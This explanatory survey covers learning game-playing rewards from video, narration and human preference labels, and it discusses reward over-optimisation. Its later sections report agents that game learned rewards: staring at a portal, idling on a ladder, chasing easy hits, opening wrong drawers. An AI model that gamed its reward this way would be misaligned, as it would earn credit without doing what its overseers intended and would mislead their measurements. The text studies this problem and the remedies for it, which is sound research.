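The videos that players post online don't record which buttons they pressed. In Catcher this hardly matters, because a paddle that moves left implies that the player pressed "left". In other games, several presses can lead to the same next frame, and a viewer can't always tell what the player caused from what would have happened anyway. A reward function that depends only on what is on the screen avoids this problem. An agent that can play the game can use that reward to learn which buttons to press by trial and error.

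Gameplay video is attractive because there is so much of it. For *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) collected more than 730,000 narrated Minecraft videos from YouTube, totaling 33 years, or about 800 times the 361 hours of BASALT demonstrations. They didn't have to hire anyone to record them. Video also helps with games whose score researchers can't access, since ordinary reinforcement learning requires instrumenting each game to extract a reward (*Pixels to Play*, 2025).

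### Following a video from checkpoint to checkpoint

In *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018) rewarded an agent for reaching the same places as a player in a video, in the same order. They worked on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, three Atari games in which random play scores almost no points.

To reward an agent for following a gameplay video, a program has to recognise when the agent's screen shows the same moment as a frame of the video. YouTube videos differ from the emulator in size, colour and aspect ratio, and some have text or a picture of the player on top. Comparing pixels would mostly pick up these differences. Aytar and colleagues instead trained a network φ that turns four consecutive frames into 1,024 numbers, called an embedding. They wanted the same moment to get similar numbers in every video, but nobody had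 marked which moments matched, so they trained the network on two side tasks that need no labels.

In the first task, temporal distance classification, the network receives two frames from the same video and has to say how far apart they are. The possible answers are 0, 1, 2, 3–4, 5–20 and 21–200 frames. A small classifier multiplies the two embeddings number by number and gives each answer a probability. The loss is

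L = −log(probability of the correct answer)

so it is 0.69 if the correct answer gets 50% and 0.11 if it gets 90%. The video's colours are no help here, because they are the same in both frames. The position of the character is a great help, so the embedding comes to represent it.

The second task replaces one of the frames with a snippet of the video's sound. Atari games play particular sounds when the character jumps or picks something up, so this task makes the embedding more sensitive to items such as keys. Training minimises the sum of the first loss and a weighted second loss. The emulator gives the agent no sound.

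Aytar and colleagues checked the alignment between videos by taking a frame from one video, finding the closest frame in another, and then finding the closest frame to that one back in the first. A perfect embedding would lead back to the starting frame. Raw pixels led to within one frame of it 30.5% of the time, and the trained embedding did so 44.2% of the time. The test is strict, but these results still mean that the alignment was far from exact.

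The reward uses one video, with a checkpoint every 16 frames, or about once a second:

reward = 0.5 if φ(agent's screen) · φ(checkpoint) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

The embeddings are centred and have length 1, so their dot product is 1 for a perfect match. After the agent reaches checkpoint n, only checkpoints n + 1 and n + 2 can earn it a reward. A ten-minute video has about 560 checkpoints, which give a total reward of at most 280.

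The order of the checkpoints matters because players often backtrack. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to fetch a key and then return through the same room. If the agent earned a reward for resembling any frame of the video, it could stand still in that room and keep earning rewards forever. Ordered checkpoints prevent this because each gives a reward only once, and the way back has its own checkpoints.

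| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow (score only) | 384 | 0 | 4,234 |
| Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations | 4,660 | 57 | 42,457 |
| Average human | 4,743 | 6,464 | 69,571 |
| Checkpoint reward only | 37,233 | 54,912 | 98,213 |
| Checkpoint reward plus score | 58,175 | 76,813 | 98,763 |

These scores are for the best policy in each game, averaged over 200 plays. The agent got about eight times the human reference score in the first two games without access to the game score. Every agent in Lintunen and Machado's 2026 comparison still failed at Pitfall!, even though those agents had access to the game score.

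However, the players in the videos scored much higher than the human reference. Aytar and colleagues list high scores between 101,500 and 101,800 for their four Private Eye videos, so the agent came close to its demonstrators without passing them, as one would expect when the reward ends where the video ends. Adding the true score gave the agent a second source of reward, which helped a lot in the other two games.

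With the embedding, the agent could learn from videos that looked different from the emulator. When raw pixels replaced the embedding, the agent reached about 17,000 points in Private Eye but made no progress in the other games. With the embedding, it got through the first level of Montezuma's Revenge using each of three different videos, and the video that looked least like the emulator gave the highest score. But each game needed its own embedding, trained on three videos of that game after a program had lined up the game screens.

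The more serious limitation is that the reward describes only the route in the video. These Atari games have the same layout every time, so that route remains a good one. In Minecraft, where each world is different, checkpoints from a video of one world would refer to places that don't exist in another.

### Rewarding what a video model expects

Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, used no fixed route. They trained a network to predict the next frame of expert play, froze it, and rewarded an agent whenever the next frame was one that the network found probable. They call the method VIPER, for Video Prediction Rewards. The reward is

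r = ln p(next frame | recent frames) + β × exploration bonus

The network first compresses each 64 × 64 image into a 16 × 16 grid of codes, each chosen from 1,024 possibilities. It then predicts the codes of the next frame one after another. The probability of a frame is the product of the probabilities of its 256 codes, so its log-probability is the sum of theirs. If the network gives each correct code a probability of 0.9, this log-probability, the first term of the reward, is 256 × ln 0.9 ≈ −27. At 0.8, it is about −57. An agent that plays like the expert produces frames to which the network assigns high probability, so it receives a smaller penalty.

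The exploration bonus is there because the most probable behaviour can be quite untypical. Escontrela and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 1,000 flips, the single most probable sequence is 1,000 heads, but real sequences have about 600. An agent that only maximised probability would look for the equivalent of 1,000 heads. What the researchers wanted was for the agent's distribution of trajectories, q, to match the expert's, p. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

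KL(q ‖ p) = −(average of ln p over the agent's play) − (entropy of q)

Making this small requires a high average ln p, which is the first part of the reward, and high entropy, meaning varied play. Entropy is hard to compute, so the reward uses a bonus for exploring instead. In the Atari tests, the bonus was larger where several networks' predictions of what happens next differed more. Without any bonus, the agents' behaviour collapsed in a set of simulated control tasks.

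Escontrela and colleagues tested VIPER on seven Atari games, using a single video model for all of them. Agents trained on VIPER's reward came close to the average human-normalised score of agents trained on the games' own rewards, and did better than agents trained with an adversarial method that also learns from demonstrations without button presses.

However, instead of ordinary footage, the researchers used the best 100 of 1,000 games played by agents trained on the true score. The videos also came from the same emulator in which the new agents trained, so the experiment avoided the visual differences that Aytar and colleagues had to handle.

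VIPER nevertheless had trouble with details of the image. In the Pong videos, the expert's opponent never scored, so that side of the scoreboard always showed zero. Once the opponent scored a point while the agent was training, the network assigned a low probability to every later frame, and the agent began to play erratically. Covering the scoreboard made the agent more stable. In Breakout, compressing the image into too few codes could remove the ball altogether. The reward then couldn't depend on whether the paddle hit the ball, which is most of what a player has to do.

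A more basic problem is that predictable play isn't always good play. Escontrela and colleagues warn that in games with an element of chance, the reward may steer the agent towards situations the network can predict with more certainty. In Catcher, for example, each catch makes a new block appear at a random position. The network can't predict where, so the reward drops just after a successful catch. A related failure appeared on robot tasks. Neighbouring frames of the demonstrations were almost identical, so the network assigned a high probability to nothing moving, and the trained robots rarely moved. Keeping only every fourth frame helped.

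Later work has used video models that can generate a demonstration on request, but the evidence comes from robotics rather than games. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents GenReward, a method in which a video generator receives a picture and a written task and produces a clip of the task being done. The agent then earns a reward for resembling the clip, and another for actions that are likely to lead to the clip's most relevant frame. On a simulated task of picking objects from a bin, this raised the average return from 398 to 822. Those agents also received the simulator's own detailed reward, so the result shows that generated video can supplement a designed reward, but not that it can replace one.

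### Matching footage to a written task

Checkpoints and predictions both need videos of the specific task. Fan and colleagues wanted one reward function that would work for any Minecraft task someone could describe, such as "shear a sheep". Their model, MineCLIP, measures how well a short clip matches a sentence.

The training data came from the narration. Players often talk about what they are doing, and YouTube provides timed transcripts. Fan and colleagues searched the transcripts for the names of Minecraft objects and creatures, and paired each of 640,000 pieces of text with up to 16 seconds of surrounding footage. They started from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, and adapted it to sequences of 16 frames.

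The training objective, InfoNCE, asks the model to pick the right text for a clip from a batch of candidates:

loss = −log [ exp(similarity to own text) / sum of exp(similarity to each text in the batch) ]

Suppose a clip of someone milking a cow has a similarity of 5 to its own text and 3 to each of three other texts. The exponentials are 148.4 and 20.1, so the model gives the right text a probability of 148.4 / 208.7 ≈ 0.71, and the loss is 0.34. Training increases the similarity of matching pairs and reduces the similarity of mismatched pairs.

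To compute a reward, MineCLIP compares the agent's last 16 frames with the task and with some wrong descriptions, such as "hunt a cow". If P is the probability of the right description among N candidates, the reward is

r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

Guessing among four candidates would give P = 0.25, so the agent earns a reward only when the footage fits the task better than chance. At P = 0.7, it earns 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45 per step.

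On eight tasks that a program can check, Fan and colleagues compared this reward with handwritten ones, which used information from the game such as the distance to the nearest cow. In both cases the agent also received a bonus for succeeding. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Task | MineCLIP + bonus | Handwritten + bonus | Bonus only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 62.8 | 0.0 |
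| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 48.3 | 0.3 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 52.3 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 41.9 | 0.3 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 87.5 | 47.8 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 | 49.8 | 8.8 |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6 | 13.6 | 0.0 |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

MineCLIP clearly gave the agent useful guidance, since the bonus alone was rarely enough. The handwritten rewards did better in six of the eight tasks and averaged 45%, compared with 37% for MineCLIP. Fan and colleagues call MineCLIP competitive with the handwritten rewards because a statistical test found no significant difference, but with eight tasks and large variation between runs, the test could easily miss a real difference.

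Agents trained with the original CLIP, which had not been trained on the Minecraft footage, never succeeded at these tasks. Fan and colleagues suspect that Minecraft's blocky animals look too different from real ones. MineCLIP's reward was also less reliable early in training, when the agent's view jerked about in a way rarely seen in human footage. The researchers made it more reliable by penalising abrupt changes in the agent's behaviour.

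MineCLIP can also reward an agent for just looking at the right thing. When the task was to find a nether portal (a gateway to another world), agents learned to stare at it from a distance, because every frame with a portal in view matched the description. Fan and colleagues fixed this by rewarding the change in P from one step to the next. This has the form of potential-based shaping with γ = 1, so an agent that stares earns nothing after the first glimpse. But the same change made success at hunting cows fall from 83.5% to zero. Someone using MineCLIP on a new task would have to test which version works.

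Four other tasks had no handwritten reward: finding a portal, finding an ocean, digging a hole and laying carpet. The agents succeeded 92% of the time at digging and 98% at carpeting, but success was measured with MineCLIP itself. Its labels had matched human labels almost perfectly on 200 recordings per task. Those recordings are weaker evidence about agents trained to raise MineCLIP's score, because such agents may learn to produce footage that scores highly but that people would reject. Agreement was also lower on harder tasks. For "build a house", the F1 score, which combines missed successes and false alarms and is 100 for perfect agreement, was only 64. Yet a learned reward would be most useful for building houses, as in the BASALT contest.

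Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results in *VLM-AR3L* when they trained agents with MineCLIP's reward on four of the same kinds of task. Success rates were 11% for fighting a spider, 31% for milking a cow, 20% for shearing a sheep and 9% for hunting a cow. Each figure comes from only 15 attempts, and the training set-ups differ, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. They do suggest that the good results in 2022 depended on more than the reward.

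### Progress and loops

A simpler source of information is the order of the frames. In a recording of someone completing a task, later frames are usually closer to the end. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, train a network on pairs of frames from expert videos to predict

distance = (v − u) / (T − 1)

where u and v are the positions of the two frames and T is the length of the video. In a video of 101 frames, going from frame 20 to frame 45 counts as +0.25, and going from 45 to 20 counts as −0.25. The agent's reward at each step is the predicted distance between its previous frame and its current one, so undoing progress costs it something. Aytar and colleagues had also predicted distances in time, but their classifier ignored which frame came first, and they used it only to build the embedding.

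The evidence for TimeRewarder comes from simulated robot arms. With 100 videos per task and a success signal, it beat the other methods that learn from video on nine of ten tasks, and it also beat the simulator's own detailed reward on nine. *Rank-Then-Act* (2026), which also takes its reward from frame order in expert video, includes games in its tests.

Frame order can mislead when the player passes the same place twice. Liu and colleagues describe an arm that reaches towards a drawer four steps before the end of a video and is in the same position again one step before the end. The two frames look identical, so the network predicts the average for both, 2.5 steps remaining. The walk to the key and back in Montezuma's Revenge could cause similar confusion if nothing on the screen showed which way the player was going. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the network several past frames.

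Looping tasks are harder still, because there may be no last frame to approach. Chen and colleagues built a small test, RingWorld, in which the agent has to keep moving clockwise around a ring. A reward that gives each position a fixed value fails, since the agent does best by going to the most valuable position and staying there. They therefore trained a second network to compare the current screen with an earlier one. It gives +1 for clear progress, −1 for a clear setback and 0 otherwise. Agents trained on this comparison learned to go around the ring.

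Racing games with laps also require players to go round a loop. But a function that can reward completing a lap can also reward circling the lagoon in CoastRunners. Potential-based rewards can't reward either. A learner trained only on footage would have to infer which of the possible loops the players wanted to complete.

Rewards based on progress can also be high when an agent makes the right movements but fails the task. The best evidence again comes from robotics. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 reward models and similar evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. They chose cases such as a robot that moves without having any effect, puts an object in the wrong place, or achieves the goal and then undoes it. They found that step-by-step rewards tracked how far the robot had progressed through its movements more closely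 than whether the task was done. Researchers often check such rewards by testing whether they rise during a successful demonstration, but a reward that simply increased with time would also pass that test.

### Asking a vision-language model

Researchers can use a vision-language model, a chat model that accepts images, to answer specific questions about footage instead of inferring what matters from it. Chen and colleagues used such models to compare pairs of the agent's own Minecraft screens and pick the one closer to the written goal. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of these models, was right for 76% to 82% of the pairs. The researchers fitted a reward to the answers, combining a value for each screen with the comparison used in RingWorld. Agents trained on it milked a cow in 95% of attempts, compared with 38% for a handwritten reward. The handwritten reward did better on two of the other three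 Minecraft tasks and slightly worse on the third. This method uses the model's general knowledge instead of recordings of play.

Labelling recorded play is closer to learning from demonstrations. In *VLMs for Videogame Data Annotation*, Schmid and Frosio (2026) tested how well vision-language models label footage of the racing game Trackmania. For each group of five frames, they asked the models whether the car was in the middle of the road, whether it was moving forward and whether it was hitting a barrier. A person had labelled the same 5,500 frames by pressing the space bar during a replay.

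Qwen3.5 reached an F1 score of 79 on whether the car was in the middle of the road, 95 on whether it was moving forward and 39 on whether it was hitting a barrier. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 93 on moving forward, because the car was doing so in 87% of the frames. On the barrier question, the model found only 35% of the frames with contact, and most of the contacts it reported were false. ChatGPT-5.4 scored 70 on that question, but its terms of service forbid using the answers to train another model. Combining Qwen3.5's answers to all three questions, using weights fitted to the human labels, raised its barrier score to 52.

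Some errors came from reading the screen too literally. In Wreckfest, a demolition-derby game, one model treated a "critical damage" warning as proof that the car had just hit the barrier, although the warning had been there all along. A reward based on that model's answers would penalize the driver for the rest of the race. Another model correctly identified the damage as old but missed the actual contact. Newer models may do better.

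In *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset* (2026), Schmid and Frosio used such labels to train an agent. They recorded 25,000 frames (about 21 minutes) of human driving in Trackmania and had Qwen3.5 answer the same three questions every 0.3 seconds. For each moment, they summed each question's answers over the next 1.5 seconds, with a discount factor of 0.99. The agent learned to predict the player's key presses from recent frames and these three sums. During play, a user can request a high or low value for any of the sums. The method therefore needs recorded key presses as well as video, and is closer to behavioural cloning with adjustable instructions than to reinforcement learning on a learned reward.

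The agent responded only slightly to the instructions. According to position data from the game, it spent 43% of the time in the middle of the road when asked to stay there and 37% when asked to avoid it. A plain clone, which received no instructions, spent 45% of the time in the middle. The clone also hit the barriers less often, 5% of the time compared with 9% and 11% for the agent under the two instructions. Schmid and Frosio found that the instructions had a clear effect in the first bend but that this faded later, as small errors took the car into situations missing from the recordings.

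For a dataset of this size, the vision-language model also saves little work. The person with the space bar labelled 5,500 frames in less than an hour, so they could have labelled all 25,000 in under five hours, probably with better labels for the barrier. Automatic labels would help much more with something like the 33 years of Minecraft footage, which nobody could label by hand.

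## What happens when an agent optimises a learned reward hard?

Agents trained on MineCLIP's reward learned to stare at a portal from a distance, and T-REX's reward for Pong was higher for long games that neither side clearly won. Both are cases of reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward without doing what people wanted. Handwritten rewards have the same problem, as in CoastRunners, but a learned reward can also be wrong because its training data never covered what the agent ends up doing.

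Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose a Catcher agent can choose among 1,000 strategies that are all worth five catches, and the reward network's estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of one catch. The strategy with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 8.2 catches, but it is still worth five. The errors are also likely to be larger for strategies unlike anything in the data, because training didn't correct the network there. A search for the highest estimate therefore tends to end at an unfamiliar strategy that the network overrates. Testing the network on held-out recordings won't reveal this if those recordings resemble the training data.

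Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it, predicts that true performance falls once optimisation passes some critical point. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that this often happens across a wide range of environments and reward functions.

### Labelling clips while the agent trains

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on seven Atari games without access to the score. People compared pairs of one- to two-second clips, and a reward network learned from their answers with the same Bradley–Terry formula as T-REX. Unlike in T-REX, the labelling continued while the agent trained. The agent trained on the current reward, people compared clips of its new play, and their answers updated the reward. With 5,500 human labels per game, or about five hours of work,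 the agents learned a good deal on most of the games.

The researchers also tried collecting all the labels at the start, so the reward was fitted only to clips of early play. In Pong, this reward sometimes captured only part of the game, and the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. The result was extremely long rallies that kept repeating.

A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added demonstrations. Preference labels carry little information (a few hundred bits per hour of human work, by their estimate), especially while the agent still plays at random. Their procedure was as follows:

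1. A professional game tester records between three and nine episodes of each game.
2. The policy trains to copy the tester.
3. The policy plays, and an annotator compares 500 pairs of clips. Each clip lasts 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. The annotator picks the better clip, calls a tie, or discards the pair as impossible to compare.
4. In some experiments, a program also pairs each of these 1,000 clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and labels the demonstration as better.
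5. The reward network trains on the labels, and the policy trains on the demonstrations again, this time with rewards from the network.
6. In each of 500 rounds, the agent plays 100,000 steps using the current reward, the annotator labels some of the new clips, and the reward network trains on all the labels so far.

The full schedule used 6,800 labels, not counting the automatic ones. At the researchers' rate of 750 an hour, these would take about nine hours to produce, and they cover less than 1% of what the agent did. In most experiments the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with the higher true score. These synthetic labels made many experiments possible but also gave the learner indirect access to the score.

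### Results on nine games

The table compares the tester's average score with that of agents trained on the full schedule of synthetic labels plus the automatic ones:

| Game | Tester | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 |
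| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 |

Ibarz and colleagues describe their agents as superhuman at Pong and Enduro. That is true relative to this tester, who never won a recorded game of Pong and scored at most 803 in Enduro. The agents' average Breakout score was also higher than the tester's, but Breakout scores varied widely between runs and the researchers don't call the agents superhuman at it. In the other six games the agents scored well below the tester, although in most of them they still beat an agent that only copied the demonstrations.

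Demonstrations helped most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert. Without them, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, however many labels it received. In Q*bert, about 1,100 labels with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one episode, already helped a lot. In Enduro, though, the tester's mediocre driving held the agent back, and an agent without demonstrations scored about 1,600.

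The automatic labels helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Private Eye, using preference labels without them hurt performance badly, leaving the agent worse than plain imitation. The automatic labels hurt performance in Breakout, where good players dig a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces around behind the wall. The tester didn't do this, so the automatic labels could favour a clip of clumsier play.

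The researchers also hired contractors to label clips. The contractors' labels outperformed the synthetic ones only in Beamrider and did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout and Pong, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes did better under the learned reward by letting the ball drop and getting an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, although the game itself doesn't penalise deaths, and the agent became passive.

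Between 5% and 10% of the contractors' labels were plain mistakes, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. Ibarz and colleagues tried to limit the effect by assuming that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. If the network gives the chosen clip a probability P of being better, training uses 0.9P + 0.05 instead. The loss for one label can then never exceed −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so a few wrong labels can't dominate. Muslimani and colleagues have since proposed a loss based on their alignment coefficient:

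loss for one pair = 1 − tanh(α × (return of preferred clip − return of other clip))

This can't exceed 2. In the limit of large α, random mistakes provably don't change which reward is best, as long as each pair is more likely to get the right label than the wrong one. But no loss function of this kind would help with contractors who consistently want something different from the game's score.

In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine that has to surface for air, but the agent never learned to surface. The penalty for ending a game was smaller than what the agent could earn by continuing to shoot. Comparisons also don't show how much better one clip is, so a pair of clips scoring 10 and 11 points gets the same label as a pair scoring 10 and 100. The reward network therefore undervalued bringing divers to the surface, which earns far more points than shooting enemies.

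### What happened when the reward was frozen

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward network from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even though the network had already learned from all 6,800 labels, which should have made training easier. As training went on, the predicted reward rose sharply while the true score collapsed.

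*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes two of the loopholes. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent climbed a ladder on the way to the key and stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, it walked back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding. Sometimes it jumped and missed, but it kept collecting the learned reward.

These loopholes make sense because each label applies to a whole clip and doesn't show which of the 25 steps made it better. Suppose the network spreads a reward of 1 for fetching the key over the ten steps before the player reaches it, so each step gives 0.1. In normal play the total is still 1, but an agent that stops just short of the key can collect 0.1 per step, or 100 over the next thousand steps. A potential-based reward would give nothing for standing still (ignoring discounting), but training doesn't force the network to learn one.

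The learned reward for Montezuma's Revenge had matched the true score well when the researchers compared the two on play from the agent trained with that reward. That agent presumably went on to fetch the key, so its play contained little evidence about what happens when an agent stays on the ladder.

When labelling continued, Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in the score but no persistent reward hacking, and they infer that new labels prevent it in Atari games. Once the agent starts waiting on the ladder, some of the clips the annotator sees show it waiting. The annotator prefers clips in which the agent scores, so the network learns to give the top rung less reward.

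This explanation is plausible, but it depends on the annotator seeing the behaviour. Under the labelling schedule, the annotator compares roughly 50 pairs of clips per round at the start of the main training and five at the end. By then, a trick that takes up 10% of the agent's play would appear in about one of the ten clips labelled per round. A trick that takes up 1% would appear about once in ten rounds, or a million steps. The annotator also has to recognise the trick as bad. The synthetic annotator always did, because it used the true score. The contractors also labelled clips throughout training, but this didn't stop the Pong and Breakout agents from chasing easy hits, because the contractors preferred clips that showed them.

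Freezing the reward is also not always harmful. The other six games showed no comparable collapse, and T-REX's agents, which trained on frozen rewards, usually beat their demonstrators, though they scored zero in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. The frozen-reward experiment used one reward network per game, so it can't show how often such collapses happen.

Continued labelling protected the agent in training, but it didn't produce a reward that was safe to give to another agent. The frozen rewards in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye had come from runs with continued labelling.

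*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a learned reward trains new agents, using the simulated runner HalfCheetah and synthetic labels. The researchers varied how long the first agent, which trained while the reward was being learned, practised between rounds of labelling. They kept the number of labels the same. More practice made the first agent better, but new agents trained from scratch on the finished reward did worse. When the first agent practised for 8 million steps in total, nearly all the labelled clips showed good running, whereas with 1 million steps the clips covered bad, middling and good running more evenly. The researchers suspect that a reward fitted mostly to good running is a poor guide for an untrained agent. A reward learned from recordings of an excellent game player might have the same weakness.

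### Rewards that latch onto the wrong feature

A reward can also fail because it depends on something that merely accompanied success in the data. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on simulated robot tasks with plenty of data. They trained an expert on the true reward, added varying amounts of random action to make worse play (as D-REX does), and recorded 324 trajectories. Comparing every pair under the true reward gave 52,326 labels. They fitted a reward network to these, tested it on 1,770 pairs from separate trajectories, and trained agents on it for a million steps:

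| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher return to the agent trained on it than to the agent trained on the true reward (45.0 against 3.4 in the reaching task). The learned reward itself was therefore at fault, and the agents had not simply failed to find good behaviour.

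In the reaching task, the training data had a slight correlation between fast-moving joints and high reward. The agent folded its arm and spun so fast that even this slight correlation produced a large return. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so a reward for moving it further backwards fitted the data almost as well as a reward for getting closer to the mouth. The agent moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

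The same thing happened in the game Lunar Lander. The learned reward ranked 94.3% of new pairs correctly, but an agent trained on it had an average true return of −747, compared with 179 for an agent trained on the true reward.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, helped a lot in the reaching task but not in the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward depends on. Leaving out relevant inputs was worse. When the reward network couldn't observe the food, success fell from 97% to 4%, as the agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time even though it couldn't observe the food either.

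These tasks use lists of measurements, such as joint angles, instead of images. A game screen contains many more things that might accompany success, which is one reason T-REX masks the score and the number of lives. But Tien and colleagues picked tasks in which they had found the problem, so their results show how badly an accurate reward can fail, but not how often.

### Recent results from robot control

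The most detailed recent evidence on hard optimisation also comes from robots. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied a program that plans by simulating 256 candidate sequences of actions. It scores each sequence with a learned reward and acts on a weighted average of them. "Gentle" search weights the candidates almost equally, while "hard" search puts nearly all the weight on the top-scoring ones. The candidates are noisy variations on a cloned policy's actions, so the search begins from competent behaviour.

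They prove a limit on how misleading the learned reward can be:

|true gain − predicted gain| ≤ σ × s

Here the gains are relative to the average candidate, σ is the spread of the reward's errors across the candidates, and s measures how far the planner's weights are from equal. If the planner spreads its weight evenly over the best k of N candidates, s = √(N/k − 1). With 256 candidates, s is 1.7 if the planner keeps the best 64 and about 16 if it keeps only the best one. The same errors can therefore do roughly nine times as much damage in the second case.

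The table shows average true returns for opening a drawer and sliding a plate. "Synthetic" rewards used 500 labels and the "human" one used 300 labels from one of the researchers:

| Method | Drawer, synthetic | Drawer, human | Plate, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no search | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Gentle search | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Hard search | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search, cautious ensemble | 801 | 261 | 406 |
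| Calibrated search | 840 | 852 | 959 |

With the true reward, hard search beat the cloned policy on both tasks, so the learned rewards caused the losses. The human labels agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs the person could decide, but hard search on the reward learned from them never opened the drawer in 20 attempts. The cause seems to be the 55 pairs the person couldn't tell apart, because a planner chooses between similar candidates and so depends on the order of such close pairs.

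Accuracy on held-out pairs was a poor guide to how the learned reward would perform under hard optimisation. The synthetic drawer reward ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its correlation with the true return was only 0.07 on the planner's candidates. Harder search isn't always harmful, though, and on a window-opening task it improved the result with every number of labels tested.

A rising success rate can also hide the problem. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle one of several drawers, using a frozen reward model that scores videos against a written instruction. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 percentage points. Training on the simulator's own success signal raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer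 failures roughly unchanged.

The explanation is that a policy under moderate optimisation changes roughly according to

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(score / β)

where a smaller β means harder optimisation. Say a policy succeeds 17% of the time, opens the wrong drawer 14% of the time and achieves nothing 69% of the time. Let the first two outcomes score 0.6 and the third 0.1, with β = 0.5 (made-up values). The new shares are 30%, 25% and 45%. Both successes and wrong-drawer failures increase at the expense of attempts that achieve nothing. For wrong-drawer failures to increase, they don't have to score higher than success, only higher than the outcomes they replace.

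Luo and colleagues used this rule on a block-stacking task to predict in which of three arrangements training would make the agent stack the wrong block more often. Training raised the share of wrong-block stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two. The same could happen in a game with several similar goals. Someone who tracked only how often the agent reached the right goal would not see that it was reaching the wrong ones more often.

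### Ensembles, penalties and new labels

One remedy is to train several reward networks and distrust them where they disagree. Suppose three networks estimate the return of ordinary play in Catcher as 5, 5 and 6, and that of an odd strategy as 14, 3 and 1. The odd strategy has the higher average (6 against 5.3) but the lower minimum (1 against 5), so an agent that uses the lowest estimate prefers ordinary play. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which deals with language models, describes this method and a milder one that subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average. Using the lowest estimate works if at least one network doesn't overrate the behaviour, but it can make the agent too cautious. Bayesian REX's 5th percentile had the same drawback in Breakout.

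Even simply averaging the rewards from several networks can help. In a small grid world with two rooms, McKinney and colleagues found that new agents trained on a single network's reward often did much worse than the original agent, but none trained on the average of five networks did worse. Single networks happened to give some states in the unvisited room very high rewards, and averaging partly cancelled these errors.

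However, networks trained on the same labels can share the same mistakes. Bakshi and Bose found that disagreement between networks understated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8. On the drawer task, subtracting this disagreement restored most of the lost performance with synthetic labels but little with human labels. It did not help on the plate task. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes the same limitation in language models, where even networks that differ from the start of training share some failures.

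Another option is to keep the agent close to behaviour the data cover. Tien and colleagues subtracted a penalty for states and actions that a separate network classified as unlike the training data. This didn't help, apparently because the agent found ways to exploit that network too. The calibrated search in the table above worked better. It checks how many of 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates the learned reward orders correctly, and searches less when that number is lower. With the human-label reward, it did not search. But the correct order came from the true return, which is unavailable in a game without a score. When the person who had labelled the training data also ranked the 100 pairs, the drawer opened in only five of ten attempts.

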